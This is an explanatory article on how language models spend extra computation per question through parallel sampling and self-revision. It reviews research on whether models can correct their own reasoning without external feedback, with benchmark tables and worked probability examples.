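# Parallel sampling and self-revision in language models, and why self-correction fails without outside feedback

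## Two ways to spend more computation on one question

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Given a question, it writes an answer one small piece at a time, and each piece takes computation. Developers can get better answers by training a larger model. They can also have the same model use more computation on each question, which researchers call test-time computation.

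A model can spend more computation on a question in two basic ways. In parallel sampling, it answers the question several times without seeing its other answers, and a rule then chooses or combines them. In self-revision, which many papers call sequential sampling, the model receives the question with its own earlier answer and writes a new one.

### How a model writes an answer, and why two runs differ

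Models work in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *Text Generation* (Wiegmann, Hagen and colleagues, 2024) describes generation as a loop. The model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, a decoding rule picks one, the program appends it to the text, and the loop repeats with the longer text.

The simplest decoding rule, greedy decoding, always takes the most probable token. Most systems draw at random instead, and a setting called temperature controls how much chance enters the draw. The model gives each candidate token i a score l_i, and at temperature T the probability of drawing that token is, in the notation of mlx.void.app's *Sampling*,

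exp(l_i / T) / Σ_j exp(l_j / T).

Suppose a model is choosing between only two tokens, with probabilities of 60% and 40% at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5 they become about 69% and 31%, and at temperature 2 about 55% and 45%. As the temperature falls towards zero, the probability of the more likely token approaches 100%.

A single unlikely token can make two runs diverge. Each later probability depends on all the text so far, so a run that starts by naming a variable will continue differently from one that starts by listing cases, and the two may end with different answers. On commercial servers, outputs often vary even at temperature 0, which should remove the variation. According to a Thinking Machines Lab analysis quoted by Willison (2025), the main reason is that servers process requests in batches whose size changes with the load. Batch size slightly affects the arithmetic, which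 can change which token is chosen when two are almost equally probable.

When a modern language model answers a hard question, most of the text it writes is working. A chain of thought is a series of intermediate steps that the model writes before its final answer. In an example from *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022), three cars are in a car park, two more arrive, and the model writes out the sum before stating the answer, 5. When Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, trained a model with 6 billion parameters to give final answers without these steps, its score on school arithmetic problems fell from 20.6% to 5.2%. A reasoning model is one that developers have trained, usually by reinforcement learning (trial, error and reward), to write a long chain of thought before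 it answers.

### Drawing several answers and choosing one

Majority voting is the cheapest rule for choosing. Wang and colleagues introduced it under the name self-consistency, in three steps:

1. Prompt the model to reason step by step.
2. Sample a number of solutions at a temperature above zero, each without sight of the others.
3. Throw away the reasoning, compare the final answers, and return the one that occurs most often.

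Voting over 40 samples per question raised the score of Google's PaLM-540B model on school maths problems from 56.5% to 74.4%. The method rests on the hypothesis that several sound lines of reasoning should all arrive at the one correct answer, while faulty ones go wrong in different places and are less likely to agree. Voting also needs final answers that software can compare, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters, because two essays or two computer programs rarely match word for word.

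Best-of-N selects an answer by scoring rather than counting. The model draws N answers, a verifier scores each, and the highest-scoring one is returned. The verifier can be almost anything that tells good answers from bad ones, such as a suite of software tests, a proof checker, a model trained for the purpose, or the answering model itself. Cobbe and colleagues trained theirs by sampling 100 solutions to each practice problem, labelling each solution right or wrong by its final answer alone, and teaching a second model to predict the label. On a new problem they again drew 100 solutions and returned the top-ranked one. They used temperature 0 when sampling one solution and 0.7 when sampling 100, because ranking solutions helps only if they differ. Accuracy began to drop beyond about 400 solutions per problem, and they suspected that such large pools include wrong solutions that the verifier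 mistakenly scores highly.

A common variant combines scoring with voting. It adds up the verifier's scores for all samples that share a final answer and returns the answer with the largest total. If one sample has the answer 12 and a score of 0.9, and two others have the answer 15 and scores of 0.5 and 0.6, plain best-of-N returns 12 and the weighted version returns 15.

Some verifiers score the working as well as the result. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, built a process reward model using about 800,000 labels from people paid to mark individual steps of model-written solutions as positive, negative or neutral. The trained model estimates the probability that each step is correct. Lightman and colleagues multiplied these probabilities to score a whole solution, so a single bad step lowers the score sharply. Five steps at 0.95 give 0.77, but if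 one of them drops to 0.2, the product is 0.16.

A scorer that can judge unfinished work can also direct it. This is beam search, which Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective*, ran as follows, here with 16 beams and a beam width of 4:

1. Sample 16 versions of the first step of a solution.
2. Score each with the process reward model.
3. Keep the best 4 and drop the rest.
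4. Sample 4 possible next steps from each survivor, which brings the number back to 16.
5. Repeat from the scoring step until the solutions are complete or 40 rounds have passed, then choose among the finished solutions by weighted best-of-N.

Best-of-N uses the reward model only to score finished solutions, while beam search also uses it during generation to choose which partial solutions to continue. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) makes this point in arguing that the best search method depends on the reward model. In beam search, the reward model's quirks therefore shape the solutions. Snell and colleagues found cases where heavy search produced repetitive steps with little content, or whole solutions of only one or two steps, presumably because the reward model gave them high scores.

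### Rewriting an earlier answer

Self-Refine, which Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, introduced, is the standard loop of answer, critique and rewrite. One model plays every part, under three different prompts:

1. The model answers the question.
2. A second prompt shows it the question and the answer and asks for feedback. Worked examples in the prompt steer the feedback towards naming a specific fault and a concrete remedy.
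3. If the feedback contains a stop signal, or the loop has reached its limit (four rounds in the experiments), the loop ends.
4. Otherwise a third prompt shows the model all earlier versions with their feedback, and it writes a new version, which goes back to the feedback step.

The loop normally returns the last version. It holds no vote, and nothing compares that version with the ones before it.

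Across seven tasks, Madaan and colleagues measured an average gain of about 20 percentage points. The large gains came on tasks such as making a reply more engaging or fitting up to thirty required concepts into a text. On school maths, GPT-3.5 stayed at 64.1%, ChatGPT went from 74.8% to 75.0%, and GPT-4 went from 92.9% to 93.1%. For 94% of the maths answers, ChatGPT's feedback was that everything looked good, so the rewriting step had no criticism to act on.

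*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) has the model start over with notes instead of editing a draft. An "actor" model attempts the task and an evaluator scores the attempt. If the attempt fails, a "self-reflection" model reads the record of it and writes a short note on what went wrong and what to try instead. The note goes into a memory, which usually holds no more than three, and the actor tries again with the notes in its prompt. The cycle continues until the evaluator passes an attempt or the trials run out.

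Self-revision can be much simpler than either of these. In *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) tested a prompt that read only "Please re-answer." alongside one that asked the model to find problems and fix them. They also varied whether the model saw only its latest solution or all its previous ones.

A system can both revise answers and choose among them. Snell and colleagues ran several chains of revisions in parallel, used a verifier to pick the best version within each chain, and then picked the best of those.

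### Where the feedback comes from

Two experiments can run the same loop but measure different things if different information enters at the critique step. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) drew the distinctions that most later work uses.

Some experiments use oracle labels, which are the known correct answers. The program checks each attempt against the label and asks for a revision only if the answer is wrong, so accuracy can't fall. Huang and colleagues object that someone who already has the answer to a maths problem has little reason to ask a model for it. These experiments show how often a model can find a better answer after being told that it failed, but not whether it would have noticed the error on its own.

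Other external feedback is available in real use, such as error messages from a running program, a proof checker's output, search results, or a critique from a stronger model. This feedback can be incomplete. Gu and colleagues gave models the errors from the public tests that accompany programming problems, and noted that a program that passes all of these tests may still fail the hidden ones.

In intrinsic self-correction, the model revises its answer without outside feedback. Huang and colleagues prompted for an answer, then for a review of that answer, then for a new answer based on the review. One of their review prompts began, "Assume that this answer could be either correct or incorrect." When the model had to decide for itself whether to keep its first answer, they found that accuracy usually fell.

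The same method can use different kinds of feedback on different tasks. For questions about Wikipedia articles, Reflexion's evaluator compared each answer with the correct one, which makes it an oracle. In a simulated household, one version of the evaluator was a hand-written rule that intervened when the agent had repeated an action without effect for more than three cycles or taken more than 30 actions. In programming, the model wrote and ran its own unit tests. This is external feedback because the interpreter supplies the result, but it is only as reliable as the model's tests, which may misstate what the program should do.

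The comparison should also account for the number of model calls. One round of intrinsic self-correction in the style of Huang and colleagues takes three calls, and two rounds take five. With the same number of calls, a user could draw three or five independent answers and choose among them by vote.

### Coverage, repair and damage

Coverage is the share of questions for which at least one sampled answer is correct. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) estimates it by drawing N samples for each question and counting the correct ones, C. The chance that k of those samples, picked at random, include a correct one is 1 − (N−C choose k) / (N choose k), and coverage is the average of this chance over all the questions. Programmers call the same quantity pass@k. Calculating it requires the correct answers, so it is an upper limit on the accuracy a user can get by choosing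 among the samples, and reaching that limit takes a perfect verifier.

The gap between that ceiling and the accuracy of voting can be wide. Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability 0.4 and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer. If it answers three times, all three answers are wrong with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, so at least one is right 78.4% of the time. Voting picks the right answer only if at least two of the three are right. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 = 0.288, and all three with probability 0.4³ = 0.064, so voting is right 35.2% of the time, which is worse than the 40% from asking once. If the model is right with probability 0.6, at least one of three answers is right 93.6% of the time and voting is right 64.8% of the time, slightly better than a single attempt.

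The contrast grows with more samples. With eleven answers from the weaker model, coverage rises to 99.6%, but the majority is right only 24.7% of the time, because voting amplifies the model's most likely answer, which here is wrong.

At the same error rate, voting does better when the wrong answers are scattered. Suppose the model is still right 40% of the time but never gives the same wrong answer twice. One right answer among three now produces a three-way tie, and a random tie-break picks it a third of the time. This adds 0.432 / 3 = 0.144 to the earlier figure, so the vote is right 49.6% of the time. With many samples it would be right almost always, since no wrong answer would get more than one vote.

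Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) state in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* that whenever the final answer must be one of the samples, accuracy equals coverage times the share of covered questions on which the selection rule picks a right answer. In the first case above, with three samples and a repeated mistake, voting picks a right answer on only 45% of covered questions.

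Revision needs different measures because each attempt depends on the one before. The repair rate is the share of wrong answers that become right after a revision, and the damage rate is the share of right answers that become wrong. If a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, and a revision fixes 10 of the 40 wrong answers but spoils 6 of the 60 right ones, the repair rate is 25% and the damage rate is 10%. The score rises from 60 to 64, but those two scores alone don't show how many answers changed in each direction. Whether a revision helps overall depends on both rates and on how many answers were right to begin with.

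### The benchmarks

Much of the evidence on these methods comes from four sets of problems. GSM8K, from Cobbe and colleagues, has about 8,500 school word problems that take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. MATH-500 is harder. Its 500 problems come from the test set of *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021), which has 12,500 high-school competition problems in total. Lightman and colleagues held back these 500 when they moved the other test problems into their training data. AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a three-hour exam of 15 questions for strong high-school students. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, according to its organiser, the Mathematical Association of America (MAA). There are two exams a year, so "AIME 2025" means 30 questions, and each question changes a single-run score by over three percentage points.

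*LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) is a programming benchmark built from problems on the contest sites LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces. A program counts as correct only if it passes tests that the model has not seen. Each problem has a release date, so researchers can leave out any that a model could have seen in training. The stronger models already solve nearly all the problems in parts of the benchmark. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 99 of 100 AtCoder problems without any extra sampling or revision, which leaves little room for a method to show a gain.

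### Three views

Researchers disagree about what limits self-revision. Huang and colleagues argued in 2023 that models cannot correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, because a model that could not find the right answer is poorly placed to judge the one it gave. Others think self-correction is a skill that models can learn with the right training but that ordinary training doesn't develop. A third group thinks the quality of the checker matters more than whether the attempts are made in parallel or in sequence, because new samples and revisions are of little use unless something can identify the correct one.

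## The view that models cannot correct their reasoning unaided

In 2023 many researchers expected language models to find and fix their own mistakes. Madaan and colleagues wrote that when a model's first output falls short, the model can often criticise it usefully and then improve it. Shinn and colleagues called self-reflection "extremely useful to learn complex tasks over a handful of trials". *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2025) quotes both passages and traces the optimism to an assumption from computational complexity theory, that checking a solution should be easier than finding one. Checking a sudoku solution, for instance, takes far less time than finding it.

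Huang and colleagues challenged this optimism by asking, if a model can correct its own answer, "why doesn't it simply offer the correct answer in its initial attempt?" The same model writes the revision without any retraining or new information about the problem. The revision prompt adds only the first answer and a request to review it.

### Revision with and without the answer key

Huang and colleagues chose three benchmarks on which earlier papers had reported large gains from self-correction: GSM8K, CommonSenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge) and HotpotQA (questions that require combining several facts). GPT-3.5 answered 1,319 questions from GSM8K and 1,221 from CommonSenseQA. To save money, the researchers gave the other models a random 200 questions from each. The HotpotQA set had only 100 questions.

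With oracle labels deciding when to stop, the earlier gains reappeared. GPT-3.5 rose from 75.9% to 84.3% on GSM8K and from 75.8% to 89.7% on CommonSenseQA, and GPT-4 rose from 49% to 59% on HotpotQA. Huang and colleagues then took the labels away. The scores, in per cent, were:

| Model | Benchmark | First answer | After one revision | After two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
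| GPT-3.5 | CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4 | CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | GSM8K | 91.5 | 88.0 | 90.0 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | CommonSenseQA | 84.0 | 81.5 | 83.0 |
| Llama-2-70B | GSM8K | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 |
| Llama-2-70B | CommonSenseQA | 64.0 | 37.5 | 36.5 |

Accuracy ends lower than it began in every row, but the size of the loss varies widely. GPT-3.5 got about 460 fewer CommonSenseQA questions right after a single round. GPT-4-Turbo got three fewer right out of 200 on GSM8K after two rounds, which could easily be chance. GPT-4 fell from 191 right answers on GSM8K to 183 and then 178. Only nine of its first answers were wrong, so it had far more right answers to lose than wrong ones to fix.

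The wording of the review prompt might have caused the drop in accuracy, so Huang and colleagues tried two more versions on GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2. The mildest asked the model to verify its answer and explain. With that prompt, GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy on GSM8K fell by one question in 200, and Llama-2's fell from 62.0% to 58.0% after one round and 41.5% after two. The wording changed the size of the loss, sometimes greatly, but none of the three prompts improved accuracy.

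They also found that GPT-3.5 kept its first answer to 74.7% of the GSM8K questions. When it changed an answer, it was more likely to turn a right answer wrong than to correct a wrong one. The roughly 330 changes produced a net loss of only about 16 questions, so most of them either cancelled each other out or replaced one wrong answer with another.

Self-review did fix some errors. In one problem, a host invites 16 friends, expects a quarter of them to stay away, and so needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest at $2 each. GPT-3.5 first applied the reduction twice and answered $18. On review, it applied the reduction once and got the correct answer, $24.

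The wrong options in CommonSenseQA often look relevant to the question, and Huang and colleagues suspect that asking the model to look for problems in its answer pushes it towards one of them. GPT-4 and GPT-4-Turbo changed fewer answers, perhaps because they were more confident in their first answers or less easily swayed by the prompt. Huang and colleagues say the underlying fault is that "LLMs cannot properly judge the correctness of their reasoning".

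### Three charges against the earlier studies

If this is right, the successes of 2023 need another explanation. Huang and colleagues offer three.

The first is the use of oracle labels, which they found in Reflexion and in RCI, a method from Kim and colleagues. These labels prevent the model from replacing correct answers with wrong ones, and on multiple-choice questions they also give away part of the answer. Stechly and colleagues point out that a simple program can solve any question with n options after at most n − 1 rejections by never repeating an answer. Some of GPT-3.5's 14-point gain on CommonSenseQA may have come from such elimination.

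The second charge is unequal cost. In multi-agent debate, which Du and colleagues proposed in 2023, several copies of a model answer a question, read one another's answers and then answer again. Du and colleagues had tested it on 100 questions. Huang and colleagues ran three copies of GPT-3.5 through two rounds of debate on the whole GSM8K test set and compared the result with majority voting:

| Responses per question | Debate | Majority voting |
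|---|---|---|
| 3 | – | 82.5% |
| 6 | 83.2% | 85.3% |
| 9 | 83.0% | 88.2% |

A single answer scored 76.7%, so debate did help. But a vote among three answers achieved nearly all of that gain with at most half as many responses, and with nine responses voting beat debate by more than five points. Huang and colleagues conclude that debate works as a kind of vote in which the model does the counting, and that the critiques contribute little. Later studies that compare methods at equal compute cover newer models and other forms of revision.

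The third criticism is that revision can appear to help because the first prompt was weak. One of the tasks that contributed to Self-Refine's large average gain was to write a text containing 20 to 30 given concepts. Madaan and colleagues reported that revision raised the share of concepts included from 44.0% to 67.0%. In a rerun with GPT-3.5, it rose from 53.0% to 61.1%. However, the original first prompt didn't make clear that the text had to include every concept, and only the feedback prompt asked about missing ones. When Huang and colleagues put the requirement into the first prompt, a single call scored 81.8%, well above both revised scores. Running the Self-Refine loop on those better drafts lowered the score to 75.1%.

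Huang and colleagues explain the losses by arguing that if a model is well trained and carefully prompted, its first response should already be the best it can give to that prompt under that decoding rule. A review request adds text to the prompt but no help with the problem, and answering the longer prompt may pull the model away from the best answer to the original question. They limit this claim to reasoning, and accept that revision can improve the style or safety of a response, because models are better at judging whether a text is inappropriate than whether an argument is valid.

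### Puzzles with an exact checker

School maths problems are a flawed test of self-criticism because models may have seen them in training and the stronger models already solve most of them. A group at Arizona State University instead used puzzles that they could generate fresh and check with a program.

Stechly, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023) tested GPT-4 on graph colouring in *GPT-4 Doesn't Know It's Wrong*. The task is to give each point in a network one of a few colours so that no two linked points match. GPT-4 proposed a colouring, then checked and criticised it in response to a separate prompt, and this loop ran for up to 15 rounds. For comparison, they replaced the checking prompt with a sound verifier, a short program that accepts every correct colouring and rejects every incorrect one.

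GPT-4 solved 16 of 100 colouring puzzles when asked once, but only one when it critiqued and revised its own answers. In 40 of the puzzles, a correct colouring appeared at some point in the loop. GPT-4 rejected 39 of these because it saw clashes that did not exist, and the loop moved on to a wrong answer. The other became the final answer only because it came after the last check. In a separate test of checking alone, GPT-4 judged 500 colourings, of which 118 were correct. It approved 30, of which five were correct. An approved colouring was therefore less likely to be correct (17%) than one picked at random from the set (24%).

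Stechly and colleagues found that the sound verifier raised the score to nearly 40%, but the content of its comments made little difference. Telling the model only that its colouring was wrong worked about as well as giving it a full list of clashes. Drawing 15 separate answers and letting the program pick out any correct one also worked about as well.

The 2025 paper extended the comparison to three more puzzles. In Game of 24, the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. Blocksworld asks for a sequence of moves that rearranges stacked blocks, and Mystery Blocksworld is the same puzzle with its terms disguised. GPT-4 solved these percentages of 100 instances each:

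| Puzzle | One answer | Self-critique | Sound verifier, pass or fail only | Sound verifier, names first error | 15 separate answers, sound verifier | Vote over 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 36 | 38 | 28 | 6 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 38 | 37 | 40 | 14 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 60 | 87 | 68 | 42 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 0 | 10 | 8 | 9 | 4 |

On three of the four puzzles, self-critique did worse than a single answer, while pairing the same model with a sound verifier always did better. Majority voting barely helped, since right answers were too rare to win a vote. Stechly and colleagues conclude that on such problems a language model is best used to generate ideas, with an outside program checking which ones are right. They also conclude that detailed feedback adds little, but on Blocksworld, naming the first error raised the score from 60% to 87%.

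Blocksworld is also the puzzle on which self-critique helped, raising the score from 40% to 55%. It helped there because GPT-4 rejected only 15% of correct solutions, compared with 96% in graph colouring and 97% in Mystery Blocksworld.

In an experiment in the paper's appendix, the researchers asked GPT-4 to reason step by step before giving its verdict. In Game of 24, its accuracy as a checker rose from 87% to 99%, and the self-critique loop's score rose from 3% to 32%, only six points below the loop with a sound verifier. The self-critique loop used no outside information, so intrinsic self-correction worked in this case. Results on the other puzzles improved little or not at all, and the graph colouring score fell to zero.

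Huang and colleagues would recognise a weakness in the Game of 24 result. The first prompt told GPT-4 to write its answer before anything else, so it had room to reason when checking a solution but not when producing one. Some of the gain might disappear if it could reason at length in both steps. Even so, GPT-4's failure to judge Game of 24 solutions was largely due to how the researchers prompted it.

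### The conditions for success

In *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) surveyed the research up to May 2024 and found that many papers did not distinguish between three questions: whether a model can improve its best possible first answer on its own, whether it can do so with outside information, and whether the final answer is better than other methods would give.

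A first answer is the "best possible" if the system wrote it using every resource it uses for revision that was already available. A system that searches the web only when it revises doesn't meet this standard, because it could have searched before answering. Running code and then fixing the errors is consistent with the standard, because the system has no code to run until it writes a first draft.

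By this standard, Kamoi and colleagues found no major study in which a prompted model successfully corrected itself on general tasks. They also found more examples of weak first prompts. In some Self-Refine experiments, the worked examples for the first answer had wrong labels, while the revision prompts had proper instructions. In several studies of harmful text, only the revision prompts included an instruction to make the text harmless.

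The survey does find conditions under which self-correction works:

- The answer is much easier to check than to produce. If the task is to name politicians born in New York, the model can check each name separately.
- Reliable external feedback is available, for example from a code interpreter.
- Developers have trained the model to give feedback or revise, usually with a great deal of data. Many of the supervised methods used more than 100,000 examples.

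Kamoi and colleagues conclude that models can usually improve an answer when given reliable feedback on what is wrong with it, but struggle to produce that feedback themselves. Their third question was whether self-correction beats other methods, and they found too few comparisons with strong baselines to answer it.

Their first condition is harder to apply than it looks, because a task that is easy for a program to check may still be hard for a model to check under a particular prompt. They count both Game of 24 and writing with required words as easy to check. Yet GPT-4's self-critique failed at Game of 24 until the checker worked through the arithmetic, and the Self-Refine loop made good drafts worse even though a missing word is easy to spot.

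In their survey, Kamoi and colleagues also say that researchers should test self-correction with strong prompts before reporting that it fails. They note that most studies of intrinsic self-correction, including the one by Huang and colleagues, used simple prompts.

### What the argument depends on

Failed experiments alone are not enough to establish the strict claim that a model cannot improve its reasoning without outside help. The claim also depends on premises about why the experiments failed, and some of these premises are much weaker than others.

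Huang and colleagues' voting results count against the idea that a good first answer is already the best the model can do. Voting over nine answers from GPT-3.5, with no outside information, raised the score from 76.7% to 88.2%, so a single answer had left much of the model's ability unused. They call the first answer optimal only for a given decoding rule, which is consistent with this result, but that narrower claim does not show that further computation is useless.

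The premise that a review adds no information has a formal version in *Odds Law* (2026). Let C stand for whether an answer is correct, and Z for all the evidence a checker can observe. Then

I(C; verdicts) ≤ I(C; Z),

where I, the mutual information, measures how much one quantity reveals about another. However often a model rereads the same evidence, its verdicts cannot reveal more about correctness than the evidence itself does. Repeated checks pay off only if each brings something new.

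This limit is real, but often very loose. For the numbers 1, 1, 4 and 6, GPT-4 once proposed 6 / (1 / 4) = 24. The arithmetic is right, but the expression leaves out one of the 1s. A checker can find this fault with some computation, using only the puzzle and the proposed answer. For a maths problem or a logic puzzle, the question usually determines the answer, so the inequality alone cannot show that a second look is useless.

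The view therefore depends mostly on the premise that a model cannot tell its right answers from its wrong ones well enough to know which to change. The graph-colouring results strongly support this premise for GPT-4 on that puzzle, but the results on Blocksworld and the step-by-step version of Game of 24 show that it does not hold on every task, even for the same model. Stechly and colleagues argue that the usual reason for expecting good judgement, that checking is easier than solving, does not apply to language models. They say a problem's computational complexity should matter little if models work by something closer to approximate retrieval than to running an algorithm. Whether current models work that way is a separate dispute.

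Finally, the view holds for newer models only if the results carry over to them. Huang and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2, none of which is a reasoning model, and the "yet" at the end of their title leaves open the possibility that later models could correct their own reasoning.

### Who holds the view now

Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State, which also ran the puzzle experiments, has been the most committed defender of this view. In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) argued that language models "cannot, by themselves, do planning or self-verification", because checking a plan is itself a form of reasoning. They proposed pairing models with external verifiers.

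The group has kept this position since reasoning models arrived. In *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues still describe using a model as its own verifier as "known to be problematic". They also reject the idea that a model has had an insight when it writes "aha" in the middle of a solution, pointing out that the only change at the next step is one more token in the model's context.

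Their account of training matters more for self-correction. Developers have a reasoning model attempt many problems, check the answers with an external program, and adjust the model towards the attempts that succeeded. Kambhampati and colleagues call this "compiling the signal from the verifier into the model parameters". This claim is weaker than the one from 2023, because it allows that a trained model might well correct itself without help in use, though that ability would come partly from the verifier used in training.

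Other recent papers repeat the original finding, mostly as background. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) states that models cannot reliably revise their own errors without an external signal. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) calls the question contested but reports that models without external feedback generally fail and may make their reasoning worse. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, 2026) cites Huang and colleagues for a narrower claim about models asked to review their work in a follow-up turn. It distinguishes this from a model fixing an error while still writing its answer. These statements show that the view is still widely accepted, but they add little evidence about current models.

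Some of the 2026 work does bring new tests. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6, then had the same model look for them. Song scored the reviews by F1, which combines the share of reported problems that were real with the share of planted errors found. A review in a fresh session, without the conversation history, scored 28.6%. A single review in the original session scored 27.1%, too close to count as a difference, and Song withdrew an earlier claim that the fresh session was better. A second review in the original session scored 21.7%, so looking again in the same conversation did not help. None of the methods found even 30% of the planted errors on average.

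*More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) tests whether small models can repair their reasoning when given the correct answer. A model that fails even then is unlikely to succeed when it has to work out the answer itself.

*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) describes intrinsic self-correction as "fundamentally limited" and reports that GPT-3.5 and a Claude model corrected their own errors at 1.6 to 1.7 times the rate of a stronger DeepSeek model. The paper proposes that stronger models make fewer easy mistakes, so their remaining errors are harder to fix. If so, a more capable model would not necessarily correct a larger share of its errors. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) instead argues that prompted revision helps on some tasks and not on others.

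## The view that correction is a skill that training can supply

Nobody had trained the models in the early experiments to revise. Developers usually reward a model for getting the answer right, which gives it little practice at turning a wrong answer into a right one. *Learning Self-Correction in Vision-Language Models via Rollout Augmentation* (2026) reports that, when models that answer questions about images were trained with standard reinforcement learning, at most 0.3% of samples contained a successful correction, even when the researchers inserted words like "Wait" to encourage one.

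On this view, language models failed to correct themselves in 2023 because of the prompts and training data of the time, rather than a fundamental limit. The argument about prompts is weaker than the one about training data.

### Neutral prompts and zero temperature

Huang and colleagues asked models to review an answer and "find problems" with it. Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability*, object that this wording hints that the answer is wrong. In their example, GPT-3.5 correctly answers that a snake in tall grass is most likely in a field. When told to find problems, it responds that snakes also live in forests and switches to "tropical forest". It keeps "field" when told instead to verify that the answer is the most appropriate one.

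They ran three versions of the review at temperature 0 on six benchmarks. One used the "find problems" wording, and another asked the model to check whether its answer was correct or incorrect and act accordingly. The neutral version avoided even the words "correct" and "incorrect". The average scores, in per cent, were:

| Model | First answer | "Find problems" | "Correct or incorrect" | Neutral |
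|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 74.8 | 69.1 | 73.5 | 75.9 |
| GPT-4 | 89.1 | 80.5 | 86.7 | 89.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 55.2 | 56.0 | 55.8 | 56.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.8 | 62.1 | 71.8 | 74.8 |

The prompt's wording explains much of the lost accuracy. Llama lost almost 12 points when the prompt asked it to find problems and gained one point when it didn't. But none of the four gains exceeds 1.1 points, and each takes three calls. The neutral review moved GPT-3.5 from 77.6% to 77.9% on GSM8K. Huang and colleagues had gained nearly six points by voting with the same number of calls, though they used another version of GPT-3.5.

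The argument for zero temperature is that it makes the verdict in the middle of the review consistent. A model that leans 60% towards keeping an answer will reject it in 40% of runs at temperature 1 and in none at temperature 0. Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues found that higher temperatures hurt GPT-3.5's revisions on CommonSenseQA but hardly affected GPT-4's. They suggest that GPT-3.5 gave its verdict before its reasons, while GPT-4 reasoned first, which left its verdict nearly certain. But if a model leans towards the wrong verdict, zero temperature will make it wrong every time.

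They liken a review to a chain of thought and attribute the gains to the extra reasoning that both give the model before it settles on an answer. One of their tests supports this explanation but also weakens their case. When the first prompt did not ask for reasoning, a review in which the model reasoned before giving its verdict raised GPT-3.5's score on CommonSenseQA from 75.35% to 75.92%. When the first prompt did ask for reasoning, the model scored the same 75.92% without any review. Huang and colleagues had criticized the use of weak first prompts like the one that did not ask for reasoning.

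Their largest gain is suspect for the same reason. A Qwen 2.5 model with 14 billion parameters rose from 73.7% to 85.4% on average across three benchmarks, but the first prompt evidently suited it badly. Its first answers on GSM8K scored 74.5%, well below the 85.2% of the 3-billion-parameter version, and even the "find problems" prompt raised its GSM8K score to 86.2%.

### Where prompting alone now helps

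*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* makes a stronger case, with newer models and harder tasks. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues tested five models at temperature 0. One task was SAT, which asks for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. Two other benchmarks, BBEH and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), collect hard reasoning and expert-level questions, and the rest were word games. For SAT and the games, the model answered and then revised. For BBEH and HLE, it wrote a critique in between. Accuracy before and after revision, in per cent, was:

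| Model | SAT | BBEH, open-ended | BBEH, multiple choice | HLE, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6 → 65.0 | 17.0 → 25.7 | 27.8 → 26.5 | 9.5 → 12.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6 → 93.6 | 28.8 → 31.9 | 35.0 → 34.5 | 11.0 → 13.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6 → 92.7 | 35.3 → 47.0 | 39.0 → 42.8 | 13.5 → 20.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7 → 82.9 | 38.2 → 43.4 | 42.0 → 47.8 | 16.5 → 23.5 |
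| Gemini Pro (3 Preview; 2.5 for HLE) | 97.0 → 100 | 80.9 → 82.3 | 84.0 → 85.1 | 34.2 → 35.4 |

Pooled across models, the gain was statistically significant on every benchmark, including the three word games. Of the 35 model-benchmark pairs, 19 improved significantly and four got worse. On SAT, revision removed about two thirds of the errors on average.

The SAT result matters most for the dispute. A SAT solution is easy to check, like the graph colourings on which GPT-4 rejected nearly every correct answer in 2023. Revision turned a right answer wrong on at most 2.1% of all SAT items, compared with up to 13.25% on the harder benchmarks.

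Those percentages are shares of all items, so they understate the damage rate, the share of right answers that were spoiled. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 35% of the multiple-choice BBEH questions correctly and then spoiled 13.25 of those 35 percentage points, a damage rate of 38%. On HLE it spoiled 77% of its right answers, but its overall accuracy still rose because 89% of its first answers were wrong and it had few right answers to spoil. That gain is hard to attribute to good judgement. On SAT, even Mistral, the weakest model, spoiled only 6% of its right answers and corrected half of its wrong ones.

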